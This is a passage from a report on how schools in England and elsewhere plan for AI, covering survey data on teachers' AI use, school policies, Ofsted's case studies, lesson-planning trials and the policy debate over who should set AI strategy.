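The Sutton Trust polled more than 10,000 teachers, and the 18-point gap it found between private and state schools is far too wide to be due to sampling error. Even if only 300 of the teachers had worked in private schools, the margin of error on the 27% figure for those schools would be about 5 percentage points. Chance also can't explain why about half of teachers report a policy while about a tenth report a strategy.

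Teachers at the same school tend to give the same answer, which makes a large survey less precise than its size suggests. The 5,298 teachers in the BCS survey came from about 2,600 schools, roughly two from each. If colleagues always agreed, the survey would be about as informative as one with 2,600 respondents, and the margin of error on its 41% would grow from 1.3 points to 1.9. That makes little difference to the comparisons here.

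The gap between Browne Jacobson's 9% and the 2% figure is less certain because Browne Jacobson's sample was small. If 18 of 200 leaders had a strategy, the 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 14%. The interval for the 2% figure would overlap slightly with this one if that study had only 100 respondents. If each survey had 200 respondents, a gap this large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time.

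Chance could account for some of the smaller differences. In the BCS survey, it could explain the 8-point gap between headteachers and all teachers if few headteachers took part. If there were 100, the margin of error on their answer would be about 9 points. The 2-point gap between schools that Ofsted rated Good and those with lower grades may also be due to chance.

Enthusiasts may also have been more likely to answer the department's survey. IFF Research drew a sample of 12,454 leaders, and 795 of them, about 6%, took part. If those who did not take part were less likely to have a digital strategy, the true share would be below 55%, and the published margin of 3.5 points would not account for the difference. The NEU surveyed only its own members, who may be warier of AI than other teachers, although that should affect their opinions more than their knowledge of whether their school has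 a policy.

### New Zealand and international schools

New Zealand is a useful comparison because its schools largely run themselves and its government, like England's, encourages them to write rules for AI without requiring a general policy. The Education Review Office (ERO), the government agency that evaluates schools there, surveyed 472 school leaders and 859 teachers in the first term of 2026. ERO's *Ready or not* (2026), published in July, classed about three in four schools as "unplanned" in their approach to AI.

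The remaining quarter or so is far more than 2%, but ERO was not counting formal strategies. It called a school's approach strategic if the school gave staff and students clear guidance, trained its staff, and provided structured opportunities to use AI appropriately. A school like Aylesbury High, which trained its staff before it wrote a strategy, might have come close to meeting that description.

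ERO's policy figures have the same problem with unfinished documents as Browne Jacobson's. It found that 28% of leaders had a policy on how teachers may use AI in their teaching and another 41% were developing one. ERO's heading is that seven in ten leaders don't have a policy, but it would have been equally accurate to write that seven in ten had one or were working on one.

The New Zealand Qualifications Authority, which oversees the national school qualification, requires secondary schools to include AI in their assessment policies. Among secondary leaders, 77% had a policy on students' use of AI in assessments, 21% were developing one, and none reported having no policy. Only 46% of the same leaders had a policy on students' use of AI in ordinary learning, for which there is no such requirement. The authority's rule does not cover primary schools, where policies on assessment (22%) were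 no more common than policies on learning (26%).

Exams matter more in secondary schools, so some of them would have written assessment rules anyway. But the pattern is what you would expect if schools mostly write the documents they are required to. That makes the low number of AI strategies in England less surprising, because nobody requires schools there to have one.

Practice was inconsistent despite the requirement. Students told ERO that teachers in the same school differed in what help from AI they accepted and how strictly they enforced the rules. In secondary schools, 66% of teachers but only 43% of students found the policies on assessment useful.

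The second comparison is with international schools. Most of them charge fees, and many teach in English to the children of families working abroad. On 4 December 2026 the data company ISC Research published a survey of 241 school leaders in 64 countries, conducted with two education companies. Relocate magazine's *International schools are adopting AI faster than they can govern it* (2026) explains that the leaders rated their own schools on nine aspects of readiness for AI. Prospectus' *Only 7 per cent of international schools have a formal AI risk assessment* (2026) reports an average score of 2.34 out of 5. None of the nine averages reached 3, the level the researchers called "Established".

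The coverage of the survey gives no percentage for schools with an AI strategy, so the survey can't be compared directly with the 2% or the 27% for private schools in England. It does give figures for some things a good strategy would include. Only 7% of the schools had a formal AI risk assessment, and 2% kept a register of how they used AI. In 62.7%, the governing body had little or no involvement in AI strategy. The schools have money, and half had officially adopted Google's Gemini, so a lack of funds or of interest in AI is unlikely to be the main reason for these gaps.

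Schools with a named AI lead scored 2.85 on average and the others 2.24. The overall average was 2.34, which implies that only about one school in six had a named lead. In the Sutton Trust's poll, up to 58% of private school teachers in England knew of someone with clear responsibility for monitoring AI. English private schools may be ahead, but a headteacher who keeps an eye on AI would count in the Sutton Trust's poll and would not usually be considered a named AI lead.

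The sample may not represent international schools in general. ISC Research asked schools to volunteer for a ten-minute survey and stressed the importance of having more than 500 of them, but fewer than 250 leaders took part. It offered participants resources that included a course on AI strategy, which would appeal most to leaders who wanted a strategy and didn't yet have one.

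## Surveys of how much teachers and pupils use AI

Hale's headline contrasted the 2% with the claim that AI is "already embedded in day-to-day teaching and learning". The claim is largely true of teachers' preparation, as about four in five teachers have used AI for their work and roughly half use it every week. It is much less true of lessons, where few teachers use AI and even fewer let pupils use it.

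### How many teachers use AI

In the NEU's survey of February 2026, 76% of more than 9,000 state school teachers used AI, up from 53% a year earlier. The union calls this use in "day-to-day work", but the 76% are teachers who ticked at least one item on a list of tasks they might use AI for. That question didn't ask how often they used it, so the figure can include teachers who only use AI to draft one set of reports a year.

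The rise in teachers' use of AI is convincing because it appears across tasks and in both primary and secondary schools. The share of secondary teachers who used AI to make resources rose from 40% to 62%, and the share of primary teachers who planned lessons with it rose from 28% to 47%.

Union members choose whether to answer, so the Department for Education's *School and college voice* (2026) is a useful check. The department invites teachers picked at random from its staff records to join a panel. They can refuse, but enthusiasts can't join without an invitation. Between 2 and 15 December 2025, 82% of the 494 primary teachers and 78% of the 497 secondary teachers on the panel said they had used generative AI in their job. The margin of error is between 3 and 4 percentage points for each group.

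Teacher Tapp's figure for the same period is a little higher, at 88%. *From novelty to normal* (Wespieser, 2026) reports that the other 12% of Teacher Tapp's panel had never used AI for schoolwork. Between 8,000 and 10,000 teachers answered these questions in November and December 2025. They answer on a phone app, so they may be more comfortable with new software than other teachers.

### "Ever", "weekly" and "for the last lesson"

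The share of teachers who have ever used AI is a poor measure of how many use it regularly, because it will always include those who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and disliked it.

Bett, an annual education technology exhibition, commissioned the polling company YouGov to ask 1,033 UK teachers how often they used AI. YouGov ran the survey between 16 and 29 June 2026, and Bett produced the report with the computer maker Lenovo. *AI use reaches 80% among teachers in the United Kingdom* (2026) puts weekly use at 52%, double the 26% of a year earlier. Kenney's *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests* puts it at four in ten, perhaps because the lower figure leaves out teachers who use AI every day.

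The 80% in Bett's title seems to exclude the 10% of teachers who had tried AI only once or twice. Another 11% had never used it, so about 89% had used it at least once, almost the same as in Teacher Tapp's poll. These measures are easy to confuse. Illingworth (2026), in *The Hour AI Gave Back, and Who Took It*, writes that 80% of teachers use AI regularly, twice the previous year's figure, but the figure that doubled was for weekly use.

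Teacher Tapp also asked whether teachers had used AI to plan their most recent lesson. Only 14% had, and 1% had planned the whole lesson with it.

Suppose a science teacher at Millbrook High, the invented secondary school, teaches 20 lessons a week and plans two of them with Copilot. She would always say yes if a pollster asked whether she had ever used AI or whether she used it weekly. If the pollster asked whether she used it for her last lesson, she would say yes only one time in ten. The last-lesson question therefore roughly measures the share of lessons that involve AI, while the other two measure the share of teachers.

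According to Wespieser, 54% of the teachers who had used AI had used it for lesson planning, or about 48% of all teachers. If these teachers account for all of the 14% of lessons planned with AI, they use it to plan about three in ten of their own lessons. They may not need AI for many of their other lessons, since teachers often reuse the previous year's plans.

| What teachers reported | Source | When | Share of all teachers |
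|---|---|---|---|
| Ever used AI for schoolwork | Wespieser | November to December 2025 | 88% |
| Ever used generative AI in their job | Department for Education | December 2025 | 82% primary, 78% secondary |
| Use AI for at least one listed task | NEU | February 2026 | 76% |
| Use AI every week | Bett | June 2026 | 52% |
| Used AI to plan their last lesson | Wespieser | November to December 2025 | 14% |
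| Have used AI while teaching a lesson | Department for Education | December 2025 | About 12% primary, 11% secondary |

### What teachers use AI for

Teachers mostly use AI outside lessons. Of the AI users surveyed by Teacher Tapp, 50% had created quizzes with it, 45% test materials, 41% letters to parents and 39% school reports. Only 11% had used it to deliver a lesson. In the department's panel, 15% of primary users and 14% of secondary users had used AI in live teaching.

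A teacher can check a quiz at home and remove a wrong answer before anyone sees it, but she can't do that when a chatbot makes the same mistake on the classroom screen. Preparation is also mostly writing, which current tools do well.

Wespieser found that primary teachers most often used AI for lesson planning (61%), reports (55%) and images (55%), while secondary teachers most often used it for quizzes (64%) and test materials (54%). This difference is unsurprising, since primary teachers plan for many subjects and write a long report on each child.

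The surveys differ on how widely AI is used for marking. Only 7% of teachers in the NEU's survey and 8% of AI users in Bett's used it for this. In the department's survey the figure was 8% of primary users but 34% of secondary users, for a category that also included setting assessments, checking for plagiarism and giving feedback. Wespieser's figure of 46% is hard to reconcile with the rest. It may be a misprint, because it is out of order in a list that otherwise runs from high to low, and the article concludes that most AI use is not in marking.

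### Training and confidence

In the YouGov survey for Bett, 41% of teachers said their school had given them no training or support on AI. Another 16% had training once a year, and 2% about once a term. Teachers in private schools were more likely to get some support (61%) than those in state schools (41%). Among teachers whose school had a written policy on staff use, only 18% said they understood it well.

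Teachers are less confident about teaching pupils to use AI than their own use suggests. Pearson's *Teacher confidence in AI grows, but call for more training* (2026) reports that the share of schoolteachers confident teaching students about AI rose from 9% in 2025 to 16% in 2026. FE News' *Teacher confidence in AI grows, but call for more training* adds that 53% thought more professional development on using AI would help. Pearson sells courses and qualifications, so it could gain from demand for training, but the Bett figures support the same conclusion.

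The reasons non-users give are less consistent. In the Department for Education's survey, the most common reason in primary schools was not knowing enough about how AI could help in the job (61%). In secondary schools, 47% gave this reason and the same share were concerned about the risks. Wespieser, by contrast, found that only 19% of non-users lacked confidence in learning to use AI, while 56% doubted its reliability and 46% worried about cheating. Both can be right, since a teacher may feel able to learn a tool but not know how it would help in the job. The department's percentages come from only 91 primary and 108 secondary teachers, so they could be out by about ten points.

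School restrictions keep few teachers from using AI. On the department's panel, 10% of non-users said their school had restricted it, which is about 2% of all teachers.

By then, about two-thirds of school leaders knew at least a little about the department's AI resources for schools, and just over half of those leaders had used them. That is about 35% of all leaders, far more than the 2% of schools with a formal strategy that Hale reported six months later.

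School leaders may know less about their staff's use of AI than they think. In Bett's survey, 45% of teachers said they would feel they were "cheating" if they relied on AI for the central parts of their job. Teachers who feel that way are unlikely to mention using AI in a staff meeting, and a headteacher who doesn't hear about it has less reason to make a plan.

### Lighter workloads, similar hours

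The YouGov survey for Bett, published in August 2026, also asked teachers who used AI how it had affected their work. Of these, 51% said it had eased their workload, but only 35% said they worked fewer hours, while 55% said they worked the same hours and 4% said they worked more. Senior leaders made up 429 of the 1,033 respondents, far more than their share of the profession, and YouGov weighted the answers to correct for this.

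Among users, 9% reported a heavier workload. A year earlier, according to Government Technology's *Over 40 per cent of teachers feel like 'cheats' using AI*, 34% reported a lighter workload and 3% a heavier one. Both shares have since grown. The share of teachers expecting to use AI more in the coming year fell from 68% to 47%.

A lighter workload doesn't always mean a shorter week. If a Millbrook teacher writes her worksheets in half the time and uses the rest of the evening to phone parents, she works as long as before but spends less time on a task she dislikes. She also can't shorten much of the week herself. Illingworth points out that a headteacher in England or Wales can require a full-time teacher to be available for up to 1,265 hours a year, and that writing worksheets faster doesn't shorten meetings or cover duties.

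Kenney reports that teachers who used AI at least weekly most often saved one hour a week (20%) or two (19%), and that only 7% saved more than five. According to Illingworth, weekly users in a 2025 Gallup survey in the United States estimated that they saved an average of 5.9 hours a week. Different contracts and tools may explain part of the gap, but it also shows how uncertain these estimates are, because teachers have to guess how long a task would have taken without AI.

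Illingworth objects that the YouGov results do not include teachers' hours before they started using AI, and that nobody asked where the saved time went. If so, the claim in press reports that other tasks took up this time is an inference from the 55% whose hours stayed the same. The inference is reasonable, but some of those teachers may have saved very little time.

Chantler-Hicks (2026), in *Teacher and leader workload rates remain high*, reported on the government's annual survey of more than 10,700 teachers and leaders. Full-time teachers worked around 50 hours a week and leaders more than 56. These hours had changed little from the year before, although weekly use of AI had doubled.

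The savings could still be real. If each of the extra 26% of teachers who took up weekly use saved an hour and a half and went home that much earlier, the average for all teachers would fall by only about 23 minutes. A drop that small would be easy to miss in a figure of "around 50 hours". To measure the saving properly, researchers would have to time comparable teachers working with and without AI.

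### What pupils do, and what they think is allowed

Pupils disagree about what counts as cheating with AI. Oxford University Press' *New research shows teenagers are divided over AI use for schoolwork* (2026) describes research with almost 4,000 people aged 13 to 18 across the UK. Only 44% thought it was cheating to have AI complete all of their homework, while almost one in five thought even asking it for homework tips was cheating. Just 15% said they had received enough guidance.

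The publisher found less use of AI than teachers might fear. Only 24% of the teenagers regularly sought out AI tools for homework, and 34% used them only if a teacher suggested it. In a short writing exercise, 72% of the pupils who were given the choice of using AI chose not to. But they knew that adults were studying them, and the exercise wasn't graded as coursework, so they had less temptation to use AI than they would with an essay due the next morning.

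Pupils seldom use AI in lessons with a teacher's permission. Only 19% of secondary teachers and 3% of primary teachers on the Department for Education's panel said pupils were ever allowed to use generative AI in set work, and 9% of secondary teachers and 4% of primary teachers had given pupils a chance to use it in class.

Secondary teachers were much more likely to have talked to pupils about AI than to have let them try it. Of these teachers, 61% had explained the risks of plagiarism and 50% had discussed the benefits and risks of AI more generally. But 34% did not know whether their pupils had ever received guidance on using AI safely and effectively.

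In Bett's survey, 57% of secondary teachers and 9% of primary teachers had suspected at least one pupil of handing in unauthorised AI-assisted work in the previous four weeks. According to Government Technology's *Third of teachers say AI has not reduced their hours*, 76% of secondary teachers who mark work had graded a piece in the past year they suspected was AI-generated.

These are shares of teachers, so they may make the problem look more common among pupils than it is. If secondary teachers each had 150 pupils, and every pupil had an independent 1 in 180 chance of arousing suspicion, about 57% of teachers would suspect at least one pupil. This calculation is rough because real suspicion would cluster in certain subjects and classes. Teachers will also miss well-disguised AI work and suspect some pupils who did the work themselves.

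### Teachers' reports of declining critical thinking

In the NEU's survey, 66% of secondary teachers agreed that pupils' critical thinking had declined because of AI, and half of these agreed strongly. Among primary teachers, 28% agreed. Older pupils probably use AI more, so the difference could arise because AI is doing harm, or because secondary teachers hear and worry more about AI.

The finding reflects what teachers believe, since the NEU did not test pupils. The survey question asked about a decline and its cause together, so a teacher who had noticed weaker reasoning but blamed phones or missed schooling had no obvious way to say so. People also tend to agree with pollsters' statements, which could have raised the figure.

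Age makes the result harder to interpret. Teachers in their twenties were more likely to agree (57%) than those aged 50 or over (39%), although they have only a few years of earlier classes to compare with. Younger teachers use AI tools more, so they may be better at recognising AI-written work. They may also be more likely to teach in secondary schools.

Teachers' impressions still deserve some weight. They read pupils' work every week and would notice if a class lost the ability to build an argument. But they can't see how the same pupils would have developed without AI. Researchers need a comparison group to study that. Kenney (2026), in *£2.5m fund to study how AI tools are affecting learning*, reported in June that the government's favoured education research body had opened a fund to fill an "urgent evidence gap" on how AI affects learning, including whether pupils now hand over their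 thinking to it.

### What goes unmanaged without an agreed plan

Most schools have AI tools whether or not their leaders chose them. Wespieser notes that most schools use Microsoft or Google systems, which now come with AI built in, and that teachers still rely mainly on general tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Without a plan, each teacher decides which account to use, what to type into it and how carefully to check the output.

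The most serious of these decisions concerns privacy. Among AI users on the department's panel, 45% of primary teachers and 29% of secondary teachers used it to support pupils with special educational needs. In Bett's survey, 13% of users used AI to help with documents about such pupils, including contributions to the legal plans that set out a child's needs and support. A teacher can do this safely by leaving out anything that identifies the child, but the surveys don't show how many do, or how many use an account that the school has approved.

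The quality of AI-written teaching materials is equally uncertain. Nobody running these surveys counted the errors in AI-written worksheets or asked pupils whether they learned more from them. One teacher told the NEU that untrained colleagues were producing "sub-standard slop", but one comment doesn't show how common that is.

The surveys provide better evidence on confusion and uneven support, because pupils reported what they thought was cheating and whether they had enough guidance, and teachers reported on their training. If one Millbrook teacher allows AI for planning an essay and another treats it as misconduct, pupils have to learn a different rule for each classroom. An agreed plan could fix that fairly easily if staff and pupils knew what was in it.

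It is harder to say whether a plan would reduce cheating, protect critical thinking or shorten the working week. The NEU and YouGov both asked about school policies and problems with AI, so they could compare teachers whose schools have a policy with those whose schools don't, but their headline results don't include that comparison. It would be informative but not conclusive, because a school may write a policy after a run of cheating, which would make it look as if policies made cheating worse.

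## What schools with a plan do, and whether it helps

Researchers have learned about planning for AI mainly by interviewing school leaders about what they did and why, and by running trials of AI tools. The trials measure how much time a tool saves, but they don't test school-wide plans. No published study appears to compare schools in England with and without an AI strategy, so the evidence on whether a strategy helps is indirect.

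### How the early adopters began

Ofsted's *'The biggest risk is doing nothing'* (2025), commissioned by the Department for Education, is the fullest account of schools that took up AI early. In January and February 2025, inspectors held 90-minute online interviews with leaders at 21 schools, trusts and further education colleges (which mainly teach students over 16). Nearly all had started using generative AI by the end of 2023.

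Ofsted calls the enthusiasts who started the use of AI in many of these places "AI champions". Most had some experience of technology, and others were curious. At one college, the champion booked half an hour with the principal a few months after ChatGPT came out and stayed for an hour and a half. Some nearby colleges had banned AI, but this principal saw using it as a skill students would need at work. The champion then visited each department with examples from its subject, such as adapting a patient's care plan for students going into healthcare.

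Champions usually began by asking teachers what they needed help with. One trust's digital lead told Ofsted that a school needs someone with the authority to lead, someone who knows about AI in education and someone who can explain it in ordinary language. In a small school, one person may have to fill all three roles. If that person leaves, the school may lose most of what it knows about AI, which is a reason to write a plan down.

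Ofsted gives two slightly different accounts of why these schools adopted AI. Its full report says leaders were evenly split between those who mainly wanted to reduce workload and those who put pupils first, while its press release, *AI in education*, says the main reason was workload. A school that adopted AI to improve learning can't count saved time as success, so leaders need to agree on their reason for using it before they judge the results.

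### How they handled risk

Most leaders started with small trials or a staff working group. One headteacher used a "pre-mortem", in which senior staff imagined that the AI project had already failed and listed the reasons: pupils cheating, typing in inappropriate content, and copying answers straight into their books. They then changed the plan to deal with each problem. The exercise needs no technical knowledge and probably takes less than an afternoon.

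Few leaders told teachers which specific tools to use, but many kept a list of approved ones. Two of the 21 had a committee to vet tools. Network managers on the committee checked how a tool handled data, and teaching leaders checked whether it had educational value. At one college, staff responsible for teaching, IT and data protection met every month to consider requests for new tools.

Leaders were more careful with pupils, especially young ones. One primary school trained all its staff and wrote codes of conduct and ethics before it gave 10- and 11-year-olds a chatbot. Teachers first demonstrated ChatGPT to the whole class. Another primary headteacher described an AI tool that produced five pictures of a doctor, all white men. The teacher asked the class what they saw. Some children noticed nothing odd, but a couple pointed out that there were no women and nobody who looked like them.

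Leaders disagreed on whether AI needed its own policy and what such a policy should contain. Many were revising their rules often, some every month.

### Few had a long-term strategy

Very few of the leaders had a strategy that went beyond the first trials. When Ofsted asked about strategy, most explained why they had adopted AI and what rules they had made. They had rarely decided what effect they wanted AI to have on learning, teaching or workload. This makes the 2% figure easier to believe. If long-term strategies were rare among 21 enthusiasts, they were probably much rarer in ordinary schools, even with another 16 months to write one.

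Evaluation was weak too. Most leaders asked staff and pupils what they thought, or counted how often staff used a tool. Some gave pupils short quizzes, but a good score could have come from the teaching or from what pupils already knew, rather than from the tool. One leader had avoided hard measures because they might put teachers off experimenting. That is reasonable in the first term but less so after two years, when the school may be paying for licences without knowing whether they help.

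Several leaders praised AI for adapting materials to individual pupils, but Ofsted gives an example of how this could do harm. If a teacher simplifies every text to match a weak reader's current level, the pupil may fall further behind classmates who read harder texts. The pupil might enjoy the lessons more and say so in a survey, so a school that relied on feedback would record this as a success.

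### One trust's route to a written strategy

One of Ofsted's case studies follows an unnamed trust of primary and secondary schools from its first use of AI to a written strategy. The trust had a head start because it had used Google's classroom software for years and had given every pupil a laptop or tablet during the Covid-19 pandemic. Each school also already had a senior digital lead, a Google trainer and at least one "digital champion" to promote the technology.

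After ChatGPT came out, the trust took roughly these steps:

1. Its academies director and chief information officer discussed AI with headteachers at their termly meetings, covering what it was and how staff should and shouldn't use it.
2. The trust blocked staff access to AI tools while its leaders learned about them.
3. A working group tested several products and chose one with built-in training for teachers.
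4. Headteachers and senior leaders saw the tool first, and then all staff got access, along with a weekly tip on how to use it.
5. With staff now using the tool, leaders wrote an AI strategy, told schools to update their rules on honesty in exam work, and issued three versions of a guide to different types of tool.

The trust also tracked the use of each tool and surveyed students and teachers twice a year. It wrote its strategy late in the process, as Aylesbury High School did.

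According to Ofsted, the strategy helped the trust communicate more clearly with its schools. The case study gives no figures for hours saved, data breaches avoided or exam results. Even with such figures, it would be hard to separate the strategy's effect from that of the devices and staff already in place, which many schools could not afford.

### What a trust can do that a single school can't

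Wielar and Andrews (2026), researchers at the Education Policy Institute, looked at trusts more generally in *Exploring multi-academy trust approaches to artificial intelligence*. They reviewed 20 articles and reports and held two roundtables in late 2025 with trust leaders and other specialists.

AI companies often offer schools standard terms that don't fit how schools work, and large trusts have more power to negotiate changes. A large trust may also have lawyers and data protection specialists who can assess a tool for all its schools. A single school would have to do this itself, and even trust leaders said they did not always understand the tools well enough to assess the risks.

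A large trust can also check whether a product works. One trust found that pupils who spent three hours a week on a learning app were less likely to get top grades than pupils who didn't use it. This doesn't prove that the app did harm, because teachers may have given it to pupils who were already struggling. But the app may have taken time away from better ways of studying, so the trust had good reason to review it before renewing the contract. The company's own figures might not have shown this pattern. Another participant complained that an app's usage reports didn't show whether pupils made progress.

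Size also brings problems. Trusts with hundreds of teachers struggled to keep track of how they all used AI, particularly when their schools followed different curricula and sat different exams. One trust required every school to train its staff in AI but found that this wasn't happening. Another found that people weren't using its first AI strategy because it didn't seem to apply to subjects such as geography or PE. The trust replaced it with separate strategies for primary and secondary schools, and was planning more for individual subjects.

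Many of the larger trusts at the roundtables had added AI to their existing policies instead of writing a separate one.

### What early adopters can and cannot show

Ofsted chose its 21 places because they had already taken up AI, and did not try to represent schools in general. It found them through the department, its own contacts and other leaders it had interviewed. It looked for at least 12 months' experience, although one place on its list had started in March 2024 and another in summer 2024, both less than a year before the interviews.

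Interviews like these are good for finding out what is possible and what tends to go wrong. They show that a primary school can prepare young children before giving them a chatbot, and that a trust can write a strategy nobody uses. The leaders' admission that they had barely evaluated AI is especially believable, because they were enthusiasts talking to inspectors and had every reason to make their schools look good.

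The interviews, like the advice from Teach First and Accenture, can't show which practices cause success. Nearly all of the 21 had an AI champion, but schools where AI projects failed may have had one too. Ofsted also spoke mostly to senior leaders, whose view of a plan may differ from their teachers'.

### Trials of AI for lesson planning

Randomised trials can show cause and effect. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds research on what works in schools, has paid for two that tested AI in lesson planning. The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) ran both.

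*ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that recruited 259 science teachers from 68 secondary schools. The researchers assigned 129 of the teachers, in 34 schools, to use ChatGPT with an online guide (Whittaker, *Using ChatGPT can cut lesson planning by 31%*), and asked the others to avoid generative AI. Over ten weeks in summer 2024, the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing the lessons in the trial, compared with 81.5 minutes for the other group.

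A panel of science teachers, who did not know the purpose of the study, ranked examples of the lesson resources by quality. NFER found no evidence of a difference in quality between the groups. This is reassuring, but the panel could judge only the resources, not how well pupils learn from them. The trial is now mainly of historical interest because AI models have improved so much since summer 2024.

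The second trial tested Aila, a free lesson-planning assistant from Oak National Academy, a government-funded body that publishes curriculum materials. Aila suggests a learning objective and activities based on the national curriculum, and the teacher then refines the plan. In October 2026 the Education Endowment Foundation reported in *AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter* that teachers with Aila saved about 49 minutes a week. Their resources were no worse than those of the comparison group.

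| | ChatGPT trial | Aila trial |
|---|---|---|
| When | Summer term 2024 | Autumn term 2025 |
| Teachers | 259 in 68 schools | 464 in 108 schools |
| Lessons | Science, ages 11 to 13 | All subjects, ages 7 to 11 |
| What the comparison group could use | No generative AI | Any AI tool except Aila |
| Weekly preparation time | 56 minutes against 82 | 2.5 hours against 3.3 |
| Time saved | 31% | 24% |
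| Lessons teachers used the tool for | About a third | About 7% |

The Aila result is impressive because the comparison group could use ChatGPT or anything else. But the time saved is surprisingly large, given that teachers used Aila for only 7% of their lessons. If a primary teacher gives 25 lessons a week, that is fewer than two. To save 49 minutes a week, she would have to save about 28 minutes on each, yet teachers in the comparison group spent an average of only about 8 minutes preparing a lesson.

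This could happen if teachers used Aila only for the lessons that take longest to plan. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend planning lessons?* reports that teachers found it especially useful for unfamiliar topics, and that new teachers benefited most. Teachers recorded their own hours in weekly diaries and knew which group they were in, so those who expected Aila to help may have reported less time. Being encouraged to try Aila may also have led them to use other AI tools more. The foundation has high confidence in the finding, and some saving is very likely, but Aila may not account for all of it.

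These trials tested a tool (with a guide in the first trial) and did not require schools to set goals for AI, put anyone in charge or check the results. The Aila trial also could not have detected the effect of a trust's strategy, because NFER assigned schools individually and two schools in the same trust could end up in different groups. If their trust had a good AI strategy, it would have helped both groups about equally.

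The results still matter for planning because use of the tool fell during both trials. Nearly a fifth of the Aila group never used it. The foundation's chief executive, Becky Francis, concluded that providing tools alone does not lead to sustained use. A plan with training and a clear purpose might have kept more teachers using Aila, but that would be worthwhile only if they needed it. Many preferred to adapt lessons they already had, which is sensible and often quicker.

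### Comparing schools with and without a plan

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a US survey that covers AI policies rather than strategies. Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), which surveyed more than 2,000 teachers, found that 70% of teachers in schools with an AI policy had used AI that year, compared with 60% in schools without one. By teachers' own estimates, schools with a policy also saved 26% more time per teacher.

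Most of that difference could come from more teachers using AI. If Gallup averaged the time saved over all teachers, including those who never use AI, a rise in use from 60% to 70% would by itself increase the average by about 17%. Each user would be saving only about 8% more time.

It is also unclear whether the policies caused the extra use. They could have, since many policies encourage teachers to use AI. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Ash and Senseman) reports that in a 2026 Gallup survey, 69% of teachers with formal guidance on making student materials said it encouraged them to use AI, compared with 51% of those with informal guidance. But a school may also write a policy because its staff already use AI heavily. Saving time is also only one purpose of a plan. A policy that stopped teachers from putting pupils' records into a chatbot might add a few minutes to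 their work each week and still be a good policy.

There seems to be no comparison of this sort for attainment or safety. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 studies in November that could show cause and effect, up from 20 in its March review, but still called the evidence sparse. In the earlier review, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) reported that AI improved students' work while they had access to it, but that results were mixed once they had to work without it. Tools that gave step-by-step reasoning instead of direct answers looked more promising. A strategy could therefore help pupils by leading the school to choose better tools, but a school without one could get much of this benefit from the government's product standards.

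Effects on safety would be the hardest to detect, because serious incidents are probably rare. Suppose 5% of schools have a serious data breach involving AI each year, and a strategy would halve that risk. A trial would need about 900 schools in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Schools would also have to report breaches honestly, and a school with a strategy might report more of them because someone was looking for them.

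### Is a plan worth the time?

Without direct evidence that plans help, the case for having one depends on the specific problems it could prevent. The pre-mortem helped one school prepare for cheating. Checking its learning app gave the trust a reason to question a product it might otherwise have kept buying. In both cases, someone was responsible for asking an awkward question, a job that a school without a plan can easily leave unassigned.

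The argument against having an AI strategy is that AI changes too fast. One college principal told Ofsted that "anybody who's telling you they've got a strategy is lying to you", and preferred to look for whatever helped with the college's current problems. The experience of the leaders who rewrote their policies every month supports this view, as does that of the trust whose first strategy went unused.

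But some parts of a plan go out of date much faster than others. A list of approved tools may last a term, while a decision to use AI to cut planning time, a named person in charge and a rule against entering pupils' names could last for years. The principal's approach also starts with a purpose, to solve the college's problems, so the disagreement is partly about the word "strategy". The approach would still need a way to check whether the problems had been solved.

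A plan takes more time per teacher in a small school than in a large one. Suppose five staff at Millbrook High, the invented secondary school, meet for an hour a month over ten months, and the deputy head spends another 30 hours writing and updating the plan. That is 80 hours a year. If Millbrook has 60 teachers, the plan makes up that time once it saves each of them about two minutes a week. In a village primary with six teachers, the same work would have to save each of them about 20 minutes a week, which is a lot to expect from a document when Aila itself saved 49. A school that small would do better to borrow a plan or keep its own to a single page.

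## Who should set the strategy: schools, trusts or government

A school too small to write its own AI plan has to borrow one, and it isn't obvious from whom. The Department for Education gives advice and leaves the planning to schools and trusts. Two University of Cambridge researchers, Rycroft-Smith and Macey, objected in *The DfE’s new materials dangerously underplay AI’s risks* that the department's support materials in effect make schools responsible for all of the risks. Since June 2026, MPs, think tanks and trust leaders have argued over who should take more of that responsibility.

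### What MPs heard

The House of Commons Education Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises the Department for Education, began an inquiry into AI and educational technology in February 2026. The committee's *The use of Artificial Intelligence and EdTech in Education* (2026) lists public hearings on 7 July, 8 September and 20 October. The committee can recommend changes but can't make the government adopt them.

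In *Schools 'desperate' for clearer AI guidance*, Jordan (2026) reports that witnesses at the September hearing said school leaders and teachers wanted "much clearer rules of the road" and called the department's guidance "quite laissez-faire". They also said it was still unclear whether AI would reduce workload in a lasting way. The witnesses included two university researchers, an official from the teaching union NASUWT, a director from the National Institute of Teaching, and representatives of the exam boards AQA and Pearson. Jordan attributes the remarks to sector experts as a group.

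Two weeks later the committee's chair, Helen Hayes, said in an interview that schools "urgently need" an AI framework (Tes, *Helen Hayes*, 2026). A framework could be a short list of what every school must and must not do, or a template for a full strategy. The witnesses' phrase suggests the first, because rules of the road set which side drivers keep to but let them choose where to go. Clearer rules would help Millbrook High, the invented secondary school, improve its two-page policy, but its leaders would still have to decide what they wanted from AI.

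The main objection to detailed national rules is that they would soon be out of date. In July, David Monis-Weston, head of educational technology at the non-profit Purposeful Ventures, told MPs that a year and a half earlier anyone could have said confidently that large language models were bad at maths, but the latest ones were exceptionally good at it (Education Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). A rule banning AI from maths lessons because it made mistakes would have lost its justification within two school years. Rules about pupils' data, or about who is responsible for a mistake, would last much longer. In its written evidence, the IET, a professional body for engineers, recommended that the department keep reviewing the evidence and update its guidance with experts' help.

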